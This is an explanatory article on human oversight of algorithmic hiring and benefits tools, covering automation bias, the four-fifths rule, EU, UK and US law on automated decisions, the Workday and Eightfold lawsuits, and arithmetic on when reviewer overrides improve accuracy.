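# Human oversight of algorithmic hiring and policy decisions, and the work of ethics officers and data auditors

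## How algorithmic recommendations are used in hiring and policy, and who checks them

Employers, courts, welfare agencies and ministries use software that scores, ranks or labels people or options to help someone decide. These recommendation tools can be machine-learning models trained on past records, chatbots, or short lists of fixed rules such as "reject anyone without a licence". The organisations that run them commonly respond to worries about error and discrimination by pointing to a reviewer, a person who sees the tool's recommendation on a single case and may accept or change it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. How much a reviewer can achieve depends first on where in the process the tool is used and how much it has already determined before a person sees the case.

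### One application, from job design to offer

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) divide recruitment into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offer. The American recruiters they interviewed use generative AI (models that write text, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini) from the first stage, before anyone has applied.

Some recruiters use AI to help set the criteria for a job before anyone applies. One described roughly this routine: a recruiter and the hiring manager discuss what the job needs, and Gemini transcribes the conversation, sorts it into themes, and drafts the interview questions and scoring rubric. He said his team did not have to do "too much beyond that". Another recruiter uses software that finds patterns among the people the firm has already talked to, builds an "ideal profile" from them, and writes a job description and interview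 plan to match. Firms were careless about criteria long before they had these tools. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that 72% of employers reused an old posting, or changed it slightly, when they advertised a job below graduate level.

At the sourcing stage, a company can wait for applications or search for candidates itself. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a recommender model has shown them a list of candidates for each job before they begin their own search, and they may use the list or skip it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that recruiters view a median of 84 CVs and contact a median of 21 people per job. They never consider the other candidates, so nobody decides to reject them.

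Suppose the woman applies on her own. Her application enters an applicant tracking system, which stores it and tracks it through each step. Employers often also use a recruitment management system, which can score applications. Filters usually run first and remove anyone who lacks a required degree or certificate. Fuller and colleagues found that 48% of the employers that screened this way filtered out candidates for jobs below graduate level if they had employment gaps of more than six months. If she took seven months off to nurse a parent, the software can reject her before a recruiter opens her application.

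Ranking and scoring come next, and the tools for this vary widely. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between résumé and job description. Another runs an AI agent that approves about 15% of applicants, and she moves those applicants on to interviews "almost blindly". A third trusts her tool and so does not recheck the applicants it filters out. Other vendors score recorded video interviews, and the firm pymetrics scores how applicants play online games.

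If the woman reaches an interview, note-taking software may record and transcribe it and summarise her answers, and the recruiter pastes the summary into her file for the hiring manager. The full transcript remains available, though one recruiter said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to it. A human hiring manager then decides who gets the offer, but chooses from the candidates left by the filters, often with a model's summary of what they said.

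### Two kinds of policy analytics

Policy analytics, the use of data and models to inform public decisions, covers two activities that have little in common beyond the name.

One use is to score individuals. A benefits agency can run every claim through a model that estimates the risk of fraud and send the highest-scoring claims to investigators. A child protection office can score each call about a child, and the call handler can consider the score when deciding whether to send a social worker. A judge deciding on bail can receive an estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, groups decisions on social benefits with recruitment and credit approval, and includes systems that follow fixed rules as well as AI systems.

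These settings differ in which cases the reviewer sees. The judge sees every defendant, whatever the score. A fraud investigator who reviews only flagged claims can clear someone the model wrongly suspected, but doesn't see the fraud it missed. The call handler hears about every child, but when she closes a call because of a low score, no visit follows, so there is little evidence if the score was wrong.

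Algorithms are also used in analysis that informs policy. A ministry that puts a draft rule out to public consultation may receive thousands of free-text replies, and a language model can sort them into themes, count the support for each and write a summary for the minister. Consultants commissioned to write a report for the ministry can also use a model to search the literature and draft chapters. Neither the summary nor the report makes a recommendation about a named person, so nobody has a case to appeal. An official can check that a quoted reply exists, or that a cited study supports the claim it is cited for. An argument missing from the summary is much harder to catch, because somebody has to go back to the replies.

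### How many employers and governments use these tools

The most familiar adoption figure is that 90% of American employers screen applicants with software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) opens by stating that over 90% of US employers rely on hiring algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and cites *Hidden Workers*.

Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 senior leaders, about a third of them in the United States and the rest in Britain and Germany, at organisations with at least 50 staff. Of the employers surveyed, 63% had a recruitment management system (75% in the United States, 58% in Britain, 54% in Germany). The survey also reports that 94% of employers used such a system to filter or rank candidates for jobs below graduate level, and 92% did so for high-skilled jobs. These two figures can only be shares of the employers that had a system.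 About 59% of all employers surveyed therefore used one to filter or rank candidates for jobs below graduate level. The figure for the United States would be about 70%, if American users of these systems resembled the others.

The number has two more limits. "Filter or rank" includes a simple rule about degrees as well as a trained model. The survey ran in January and February 2020, nearly three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot cover the drafting and summarising that recruiters now describe.

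A second popular figure, 99% of Fortune 500 companies, has a similar weakness. Fuller and colleagues, citing the company Jobscan, give it as the share of these firms that have an applicant tracking system, which may only organize applicants' files. Kaya and Bogers give it as the share "reportedly using algorithms and AI" in hiring, which is a much stronger claim.

Counts of a single vendor's customers are more reliable, though incomplete. According to Bommasani and colleagues, users of HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software, included more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies in May 2023. The agencies are counted as employers, so the figure doesn't show how many governments use models to score benefit claims or summarise consultations. Surati and colleagues cite studies that put workplace adoption of generative AI as high as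 80%, but that figure covers work in general, not hiring.

### Case review and system oversight

People can check a recommendation tool by reviewing individual recommendations (case review) or by examining its design, data and pattern of outcomes across many cases (system oversight). For example, a recruiter does case review by reinstating a carer whom the tool rejected for a seven-month gap in her résumé. If someone notices that the gap filter removes carers in general and switches it off, that is system oversight, and it also helps applicants nobody at the company knows by name.

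Engineers and lawyers often distinguish between a human "in the loop", who influences every decision cycle of the system, and a human "on the loop", who monitors its behaviour and intervenes only as needed. Kaya and Bogers take these terms from Methnani and colleagues. The terms only partly match case review and system oversight. Case review of every recommendation puts a human in the loop, but a supervisor on the loop may also spend the day answering alarms about single cases. Much of system oversight happens when the tool is not running, either before launch or in an audit afterwards.

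TechDispatch treats oversight of the running system as potentially the most consequential kind, because an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. This argument is sound for outputs that reach an operator, but in ranked screening most may not. If a tool passes the top 20 of 200 applications to a reviewer with perfect judgment and unlimited time, she will remove every unsuitable person among the 20 but find no suitable people among the other 180, because she never sees their applications. Her record of overrides may still look excellent. Later experience won't correct the tool's mistaken rejections either, because the employer can observe a bad hire at work but not a good applicant who went elsewhere.

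Of the leaders Fuller and colleagues surveyed, 78% estimated that filtering removed at least half of the candidates for jobs below graduate level. Among those with a recruitment management system, 94% thought the process at least sometimes removed people who could have done such a job but did not fit the exact criteria.

Whether a low rank amounts to a rejection depends partly on the number of applications. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied drew an average of 2,404 each. The researchers consider it very likely that employers rejected the people whom the tool did not recommend, though they could not observe the final decisions. Reviewers reach further down the ranking when there are fewer applications. In earlier work that the researchers cite, people ranked in the bottom half were shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the time. Kaya and Bogers class the Jobindex recruiters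 as in the loop because they have final responsibility for whom they contact, but even these recruiters see a median of only 84 CVs per job, fewer than one in 2,000 of the 180,000 in the database. The search engine and the recommender sort the database, though most people in it would not suit any given vacancy.

### How reviewers misjudge advice

When a recommendation reaches a reviewer, she can go wrong by following it or by ignoring it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong. A recruiter shows this bias if she rejects an applicant because the screen shows "42% match", even though the résumé in front of her lists every skill the job requires. Good tools can also make people lazy. Kaya and Bogers describe work by Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did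 better with lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. According to Kaya and Bogers, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found that recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from AI. This distrust underlies algorithm aversion, but rejecting the algorithm's advice is an error only when that advice was better. A count of overrides is therefore not enough to establish aversion.

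Selective adherence means following advice when it matches one's own beliefs or stereotypes and ignoring it when it does not. For example, a recruiter might accept a low score for a woman applying to drive a forklift but ignore the same score for a man. This is hard to detect because each decision looks reasonable by itself and the overall rate of agreement with the tool can be normal. The closest hiring evidence that Kaya and Bogers discuss is an experiment in which people chose from AI-generated slates balanced by gender. Balancing the slates reduced gender bias in some professions, but bias persisted in others where the choosers had strong preferences. This result is consistent with selective adherence but does not show it, because a balanced slate does not advise anyone to prefer a particular candidate.

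### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Comparing a few hundred decisions can reveal a stereotype that is invisible in any one of them. The basic measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass a given step. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention from US employment guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning a difference large enough to prompt scrutiny.

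Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a tool passes 80 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, below the line. Bommasani and colleagues, following guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, also require that chance be an unlikely explanation. Their test divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error, which comes from the pass rate of both groups together (125 of 350, or 0.357):

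z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.357 × 0.643 × (1/200 + 1/150)) ≈ 1.93

This gap falls just short of the 1.96 threshold. Doubling every number, to 400 men and 300 women with the same pass rates, raises z to about 2.73. The impact ratio stays the same, but the tool now fails both tests. A small employer can therefore use a tool with unequal pass rates for a long time before the gap becomes statistically significant.

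The choice of cases to count matters as much as the formula. Bommasani and colleagues argue for testing each position separately. They give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, where the selection rates for men and women can match if the two jobs are pooled. The ratio also doesn't measure how well a tool identifies qualified applicants. A lottery would pass the four-fifths test nearly every time, given enough applicants, even though it ignores their qualifications. A low ratio does not by itself make the employer's conduct illegal.

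The official standing of the four-fifths rule in the United States is in doubt. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, an article on a little-known site, reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December 2026, and adds that employers remain liable under federal law for practices with a disparate impact. New York City's rules for bias audits, which test whether a tool's outcomes differ between groups, also use the impact ratios on which the four-fifths rule is based.

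### The reviewer, the ethics officer and the data auditor

The reviewer sees one recommendation at a time, along with whatever else is in the file, and can change the outcome of that case. An ethics officer is an employee responsible for ensuring that the organisation's use of data and AI meets ethical and legal standards. The officer can look across purchases, projects and complaints, and can change or stop a tool as far as senior management allows. A data auditor is a person or firm, ideally independent of the tool's owner, that examines data, models and outcomes against a stated standard. The auditor can see the rejections if the owner hands over the records, but can only report its findings.

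## What the law requires of human review

Suppose a tool ranks 300 applicants for a job and recommends interviewing the top 40 and rejecting the other 260. A recruiter with the authority to change any of these recommendations approves all 300 in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each. Under some laws, the employer's duties depend on whether her review counts as real human involvement. Other laws base the duties on what the tool is for or whom it rejects, so her approval makes no difference.

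### "Solely" automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. An employer may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the employer relies on contract or consent, the applicant can present her side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

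The word "solely" gives employers an easy way to avoid Article 22. Without the recruiter, the employer has to justify the automation and let rejected applicants reach a human. If it pays a recruiter to click "approve" for an hour, a human has taken part in all 300 decisions, and Article 22, read literally, no longer applies. The same 260 people are rejected, but they lose the right to contest the decision under that article.

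European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines completed in 2018, where they wrote that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the automated result without any actual influence on it does not count. The recruiter has the authority but probably fails the rest of this test, because 12 seconds is too short to weigh a résumé against a job description. The absence of overrides is weaker evidence, because a careful reviewer with an accurate tool would also change few decisions.

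In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's role in the decisions was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed another loophole by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, whom the lender then turned down. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. A narrower reading would have left the applicant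 with no one obliged to explain the score, since the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA, which could, denied making the decision.

The case was about credit, but Article 22 also covers hiring. If an outside vendor scores the 300 applicants and the recruiter follows every score, the vendor has arguably made 300 automated decisions, even though the recruiter formally made each one. If the employer runs the tool itself, no separate company can be held responsible, and the question is again whether the recruiter's involvement was real. The ruling also sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". A recruiter who departs from the ranking 30 times in 300 would be a much harder case to decide than one who never does.

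### The British test

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Here the ranking is entirely profiling and the recruiter adds nothing to it, so her involvement would probably not count as meaningful. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

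The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, set out more detailed expectations before the Act. In its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, as revised in March 2023, it expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the tool's recommendation and to consider all the available input data and other factors. It also expects them to have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. In June 2025 the regulator announced plans to update its guidance on automated decisions and write a statutory code of practice.

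The 2025 Act also changed what happens when a reviewer fails the test. British employers used to need one of the three justifications in Article 22 to automate a significant decision. They may now automate most such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain more tightly restricted. The employer in the example would therefore owe its applicants these safeguards, but would not usually break the law just by automating. This gives it less reason to hire a nominal reviewer, though applicants also have less protection against automation.

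### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no "solely" threshold because its duties depend on the tool's purpose. It classes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, along with tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions, for instance because they only do preparatory work, unless they profile people. Adding a recruiter to the process therefore does not take the ranking tool outside the Act.

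Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the provider, the company that develops the tool or puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a recommendation, and stop the system. It must also enable them to keep in mind that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, which in hiring is usually the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

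Our recruiter could come close to meeting these requirements. She may have taken a course on the tool, seen a warning about automation bias on its login page, and had an override button available throughout the hour. An applicant's lawyer could argue that 12 seconds per case is not "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload.

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine this problem in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). By naming the bias, the Act requires providers to address a finding from psychology, but only by enabling awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether that is enough, or whether the law should regulate the risk of biased decisions directly. Enforcement would also be difficult, because to show that the recruiter over-relied on the tool, an inspector would need to know which recommendations were wrong and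 whether the recruiter had information that should have led her to reject them.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act puts too much of this duty on providers. A provider controls the screen the recruiter looks at, but not her workload or her manager's targets, which can also cause automation bias. The employer controls both, yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should draw on research into how people work with AI. Article 14 leaves out algorithm aversion and selective adherence, so a reviewer could be aware of automation bias, the only bias it names, and still override the tool only for applicants she likes.

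None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and benefits tools and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, European applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

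### Rules in American states

California has three relevant sets of rules, and a recruiter's review has a different legal effect under each. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that the state's Civil Rights Council has applied discrimination law to automated employment systems through regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025. These regulations cover even systems that only facilitate a human decision, so human review doesn't exempt a tool. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court may consider whether they tested for bias.

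The California Privacy Protection Agency kept a threshold but defined it more tightly. Its rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses already using such tools must comply from January 2027. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter almost certainly fails the second requirement. Her employer would then have duties such as telling applicants about the tool beforehand.

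The newest law, California's SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision.

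A manager who approves 300 automated disciplinary warnings in an hour can't just click "approve". She needs information that supports each warning, such as work product, evaluations or witness interviews. If she can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer is not allowed to rely on it. However, CDF Labor Law reports that she may use the tool's input data as corroboration. If a faulty badge reader recorded an employee as late, the badge data would contain the same error.

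An earlier, stricter version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Earlier drafts also let workers sue. As summarized in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the enacted law gives enforcement powers only to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Relying on a tool "solely" is also hard to distinguish from relying on it "primarily", as the law firm Fisher Phillips pointed out about California's "No Robo Bosses" proposals. An employer could also avoid the duty to corroborate by denying that it relied primarily on the tool.

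Other states give less weight to human review. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect in recruitment and other employment decisions, whether or not a recruiter approved each result. Employers must also tell people that they use it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law covers tools that materially influence a decision, even if a person makes it, and provides for human review after an adverse outcome. Whether New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit also depends on how much the tool assists or replaces human discretion.

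Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site. Mills does not say how much weight a court would give to a recruiter's approval of the software's output.

### Federal law and disparate impact

No general federal statute requires a person to review hiring recommendations. The main protection is discrimination law, above all Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, sex and other characteristics. Under disparate impact doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes one group, even unintentionally, unless it can show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the tool in our example rejects women at a much higher rate than men, the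 recruiter's approval is no defence. The disparity would be the same if she had spent ten minutes on each file and still followed the tool every time.

The federal government has been retreating from disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in a memorandum that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines conflict with Title VII (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). Fourteen state attorneys general replied on 17 September that the doctrine remained valid under state and federal law. An executive order or a memorandum cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, but enforcement now depends more on private lawsuits and the states.

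### Mobley v. Workday

The leading private case is against Workday, a vendor of human resources software, rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every application failed. He alleges that the company's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to his complaint, he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

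Workday replied that employment discrimination law did not cover it because it only supplies software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the federal claims to continue on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Federal law counts an employer's agent as an employer, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that customers delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday's tools. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. At this stage she had to accept Mobley's factual allegations as true, so she did not decide whether the tools had rejected him or anyone else unlawfully.

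Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers using it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know about the screening. Lin concluded that without agency liability, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Having a recruiter approve the tool's list every day would not change this, since she wouldn't know about the screening either.

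The lawsuit has since grown to four named plaintiffs. In March 2026 Lin let disparate impact claims proceed (Mealey's, *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*, 2026). On 22 June she ruled that claims under California's discrimination law can continue because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Under that law Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

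A disability claim also survived. It alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. A filter for employment gaps removes carers in a similar way. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add either. On 6 July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of reports on the case.

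The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group. Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action over age discrimination in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break it up and to refuse wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that it sells software and made none of the disputed hiring decisions. It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also contends that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. According to Workday, applicants report the same silence and rejections from nearly 500 employers that never switched those features on as from 112 that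 did.

Human review is therefore part of Workday's defence. The claim that its customers delegated rejection to the software is weaker if their recruiters read the applications and made up their own minds, and stronger if they approved the software's decisions on 300 an hour. The complaint quotes Workday's website as advertising software that works by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

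Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether customers delegated their decisions, whether the tools disproportionately exclude any group, or whether any such exclusion was unlawful. The plaintiffs will have to argue these points without Workday's bias-testing data, because a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it, as Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

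### Kistler v. Eightfold

Eightfold sells software that gives job applicants a "Match Score", which employers use to rank them. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, the plaintiffs argue that this score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). They allege that Eightfold compiled their personal data without the required disclosures or consent, and that its software labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reviews them, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). They also bring a claim under a similar California law, and neither claim depends on proving discrimination.

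If they are right, an employer would need an applicant's written permission before obtaining a score and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She could also dispute errors. As in the SCHUFA case, the duties would begin with the score. They would apply even if a recruiter spent an hour on each application, because Congress wrote the Act for reports that people read before deciding.

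Eightfold denies that it is a consumer reporting agency. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company moved to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that the Act does not cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use. That motion is the latest reported step. Part of the dispute is factual, because the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold also uses social media profiles, which applicants did not submit to the employer.

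## When a reviewer can improve on a recommendation

A recruiter who spends ten minutes on every file and freely overrides the hiring tool would pass most legal tests of meaningful involvement, but her employer could still make worse decisions than if it had followed the tool every time. Whether her review improves the decisions depends on how often the tool is wrong and how well she can tell its errors from its correct outputs.

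### The break-even condition

Take a yes/no decision, such as whether to interview an applicant, and assume that each case has a right answer. The tool gets a share e of cases wrong. The reviewer reverses a share d of those errors, and each reversal fixes a decision, because with two options the opposite of a wrong answer is right. She also reverses a share f of the correct outputs, and each of those reversals spoils a decision. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

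e × d > (1 − e) × f

If a tool errs in 10% of 1,000 cases, 100 of its recommendations are wrong and 900 are right. A reviewer who catches half the errors corrects 50 decisions. If she also reverses 5% of the correct recommendations, she introduces 45 errors, for a net gain of 5 correct decisions. If she reverses 10%, she introduces 90 errors, for a net loss of 40.

| Tool's error rate (e) | Errors reversed (d) | Correct outputs reversed (f) | Fixed | Spoiled | Net change per 1,000 |
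|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 | −40 |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | −39 |

The last row pairs the first reviewer with a better tool. Her skill is unchanged, but she has fewer errors to find and more correct outputs that she could wrongly reverse. For her review to reduce errors overall, d must be more than 9 times f at an error rate of 10%, and more than 49 times f at 2%. At the 2% rate, even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than she removed if she reversed more than about 2% of the correct outputs.

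Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, apply the same calculation to AI systems that overrule a majority vote among AI answers. They subtract the correct answers lost from the errors corrected and divide by the number of cases. For yes/no decisions, a reviewer therefore improves on the tool if more than half of her overrides are right, even if she is less accurate overall. For example, a recruiter who would get 75% of cases right on her own can improve on a tool that gets 90% right. If she overrides it in just 20 cases where she knows something relevant that it had no data on, and is right in 15 of them, she corrects 15 errors and introduces 5, so the employer gains 10 correct decisions.

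Keeping an AI's correct answers can improve accuracy more than rejecting its wrong ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two ways of combining people with an AI that was right 77% of the time across ten datasets. In one, people saw the AI's advice before making their final choice. In the other, a person and the AI chose independently, and a second person broke any tie. When the two disagreed and the AI was wrong, the tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received it as advice. The tiebreak method was still more accurate overall, because the tiebreakers more often sided with the AI when it was right.

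An employer's records show how often a reviewer overrides recommendations, but not d or f, because the employer rarely learns which rejections were wrong. Researchers can measure d and f by giving reviewers tasks with known answers.

### When errors differ in cost or fall on one group

So far every error has counted equally, but some do more harm than others. Suppose a benefits agency's tool recommends stopping 1,000 payments as fraudulent, and 100 of the claims are legitimate. A reviewer restores 50 of the legitimate payments but also lets 90 fraudulent ones continue, so the agency makes 40 more errors than if it had followed the tool. Her review is still worthwhile if wrongly stopping a payment does more than 1.8 times (90 / 50) as much harm as wrongly continuing one, which is plausible if some claimants would lose their homes. The agency has to decide how much worse one error is than the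 other, because accuracy figures don't measure harm.

Review also takes time. At five minutes a case, it takes the recruiter who gains 5 correct decisions per 1,000 about 83 hours to review those 1,000 cases, or nearly 17 hours for each additional correct decision.

Errors can also be concentrated in one group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 job applicants are carers returning from a break, and the tool errs on 40 of them and on 60 of the other 900. Its overall error rate is still 10%, and the reviewer who catches half the errors and reverses a tenth of the correct outputs still leaves 40 fewer correct decisions overall. But she corrects 20 errors and introduces 6 among the carers, while she corrects 30 and introduces 84 among the other applicants, so the employer would do better to have her review only the carers.

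A reviewer can improve decisions slightly overall while making them worse for one group. Suppose the recruiter who gains 5 decisions distrusts career gaps herself and catches none of the tool's errors about carers. All 50 errors she corrects are then about other applicants. If she reverses 5% of the correct outputs in each group, she gets 3 more decisions about carers wrong, and the errors about them rise from 40 to 43.

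### Where good and bad overrides come from

Useful overrides usually depend on information the tool doesn't have. A recruiter may know that an applicant's last employer went bankrupt, which explains a short stint on his résumé. A caseworker may know that two claimants at one address live in separate flats. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) add in *Humans in the Loop* that algorithms lack people's tacit knowledge and do badly on unusual cases, which are rare in training data. People can also notice when a tool relies on a poor proxy for the quality an employer wants.

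Such knowledge is useful only if the reviewer applies it selectively. If she overrides at random, d equals f, and she introduces more errors than she corrects whenever the tool is right more than half the time. Randomly reversing a tenth of the outputs of a tool that is 90% accurate corrects 10 decisions per 1,000 and makes 90 others wrong. A reviewer whose standards drift between morning and afternoon adds some of this randomness.

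A reviewer's prejudice harms some groups more than others. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites evidence that American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Fatigue is more likely to stop a reviewer from overriding at all. If d and f both fall to zero, the decisions are exactly as accurate as the tool, and the employer pays for a review that changes no decisions.

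Seeing the recommendation can also make an error harder to catch. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people a model's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why effort falls as the tool improves

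The reviewer's skill varies with how hard she chooses to look. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can follow the tool without effort or work to learn the right answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. She will then check only when the tool leaves her less than 90% sure. If it leaves her 85% sure, she checks every case and gets all of them right. If a better tool leaves her 92% sure, she never checks and gets 8% wrong.

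In the full model, accuracy is perfect with a useless tool, falls as the tool improves, and recovers as the tool approaches perfection. The perfect scores depend on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth, but Dell'Acqua argues that the tension remains without that assumption. He also tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters.

Paying for accuracy becomes expensive for the same reason. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of carefully checking a case at $1, and checking catches half the errors. If the tool errs 10% of the time, checking raises her chance of a correct decision by 5 percentage points, so she needs a bonus of at least $20 per correct decision to make checking worthwhile. At a 2% error rate, the bonus must be at least $100. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming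 the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment rule based only on observed accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the tool's error rate approaches zero.

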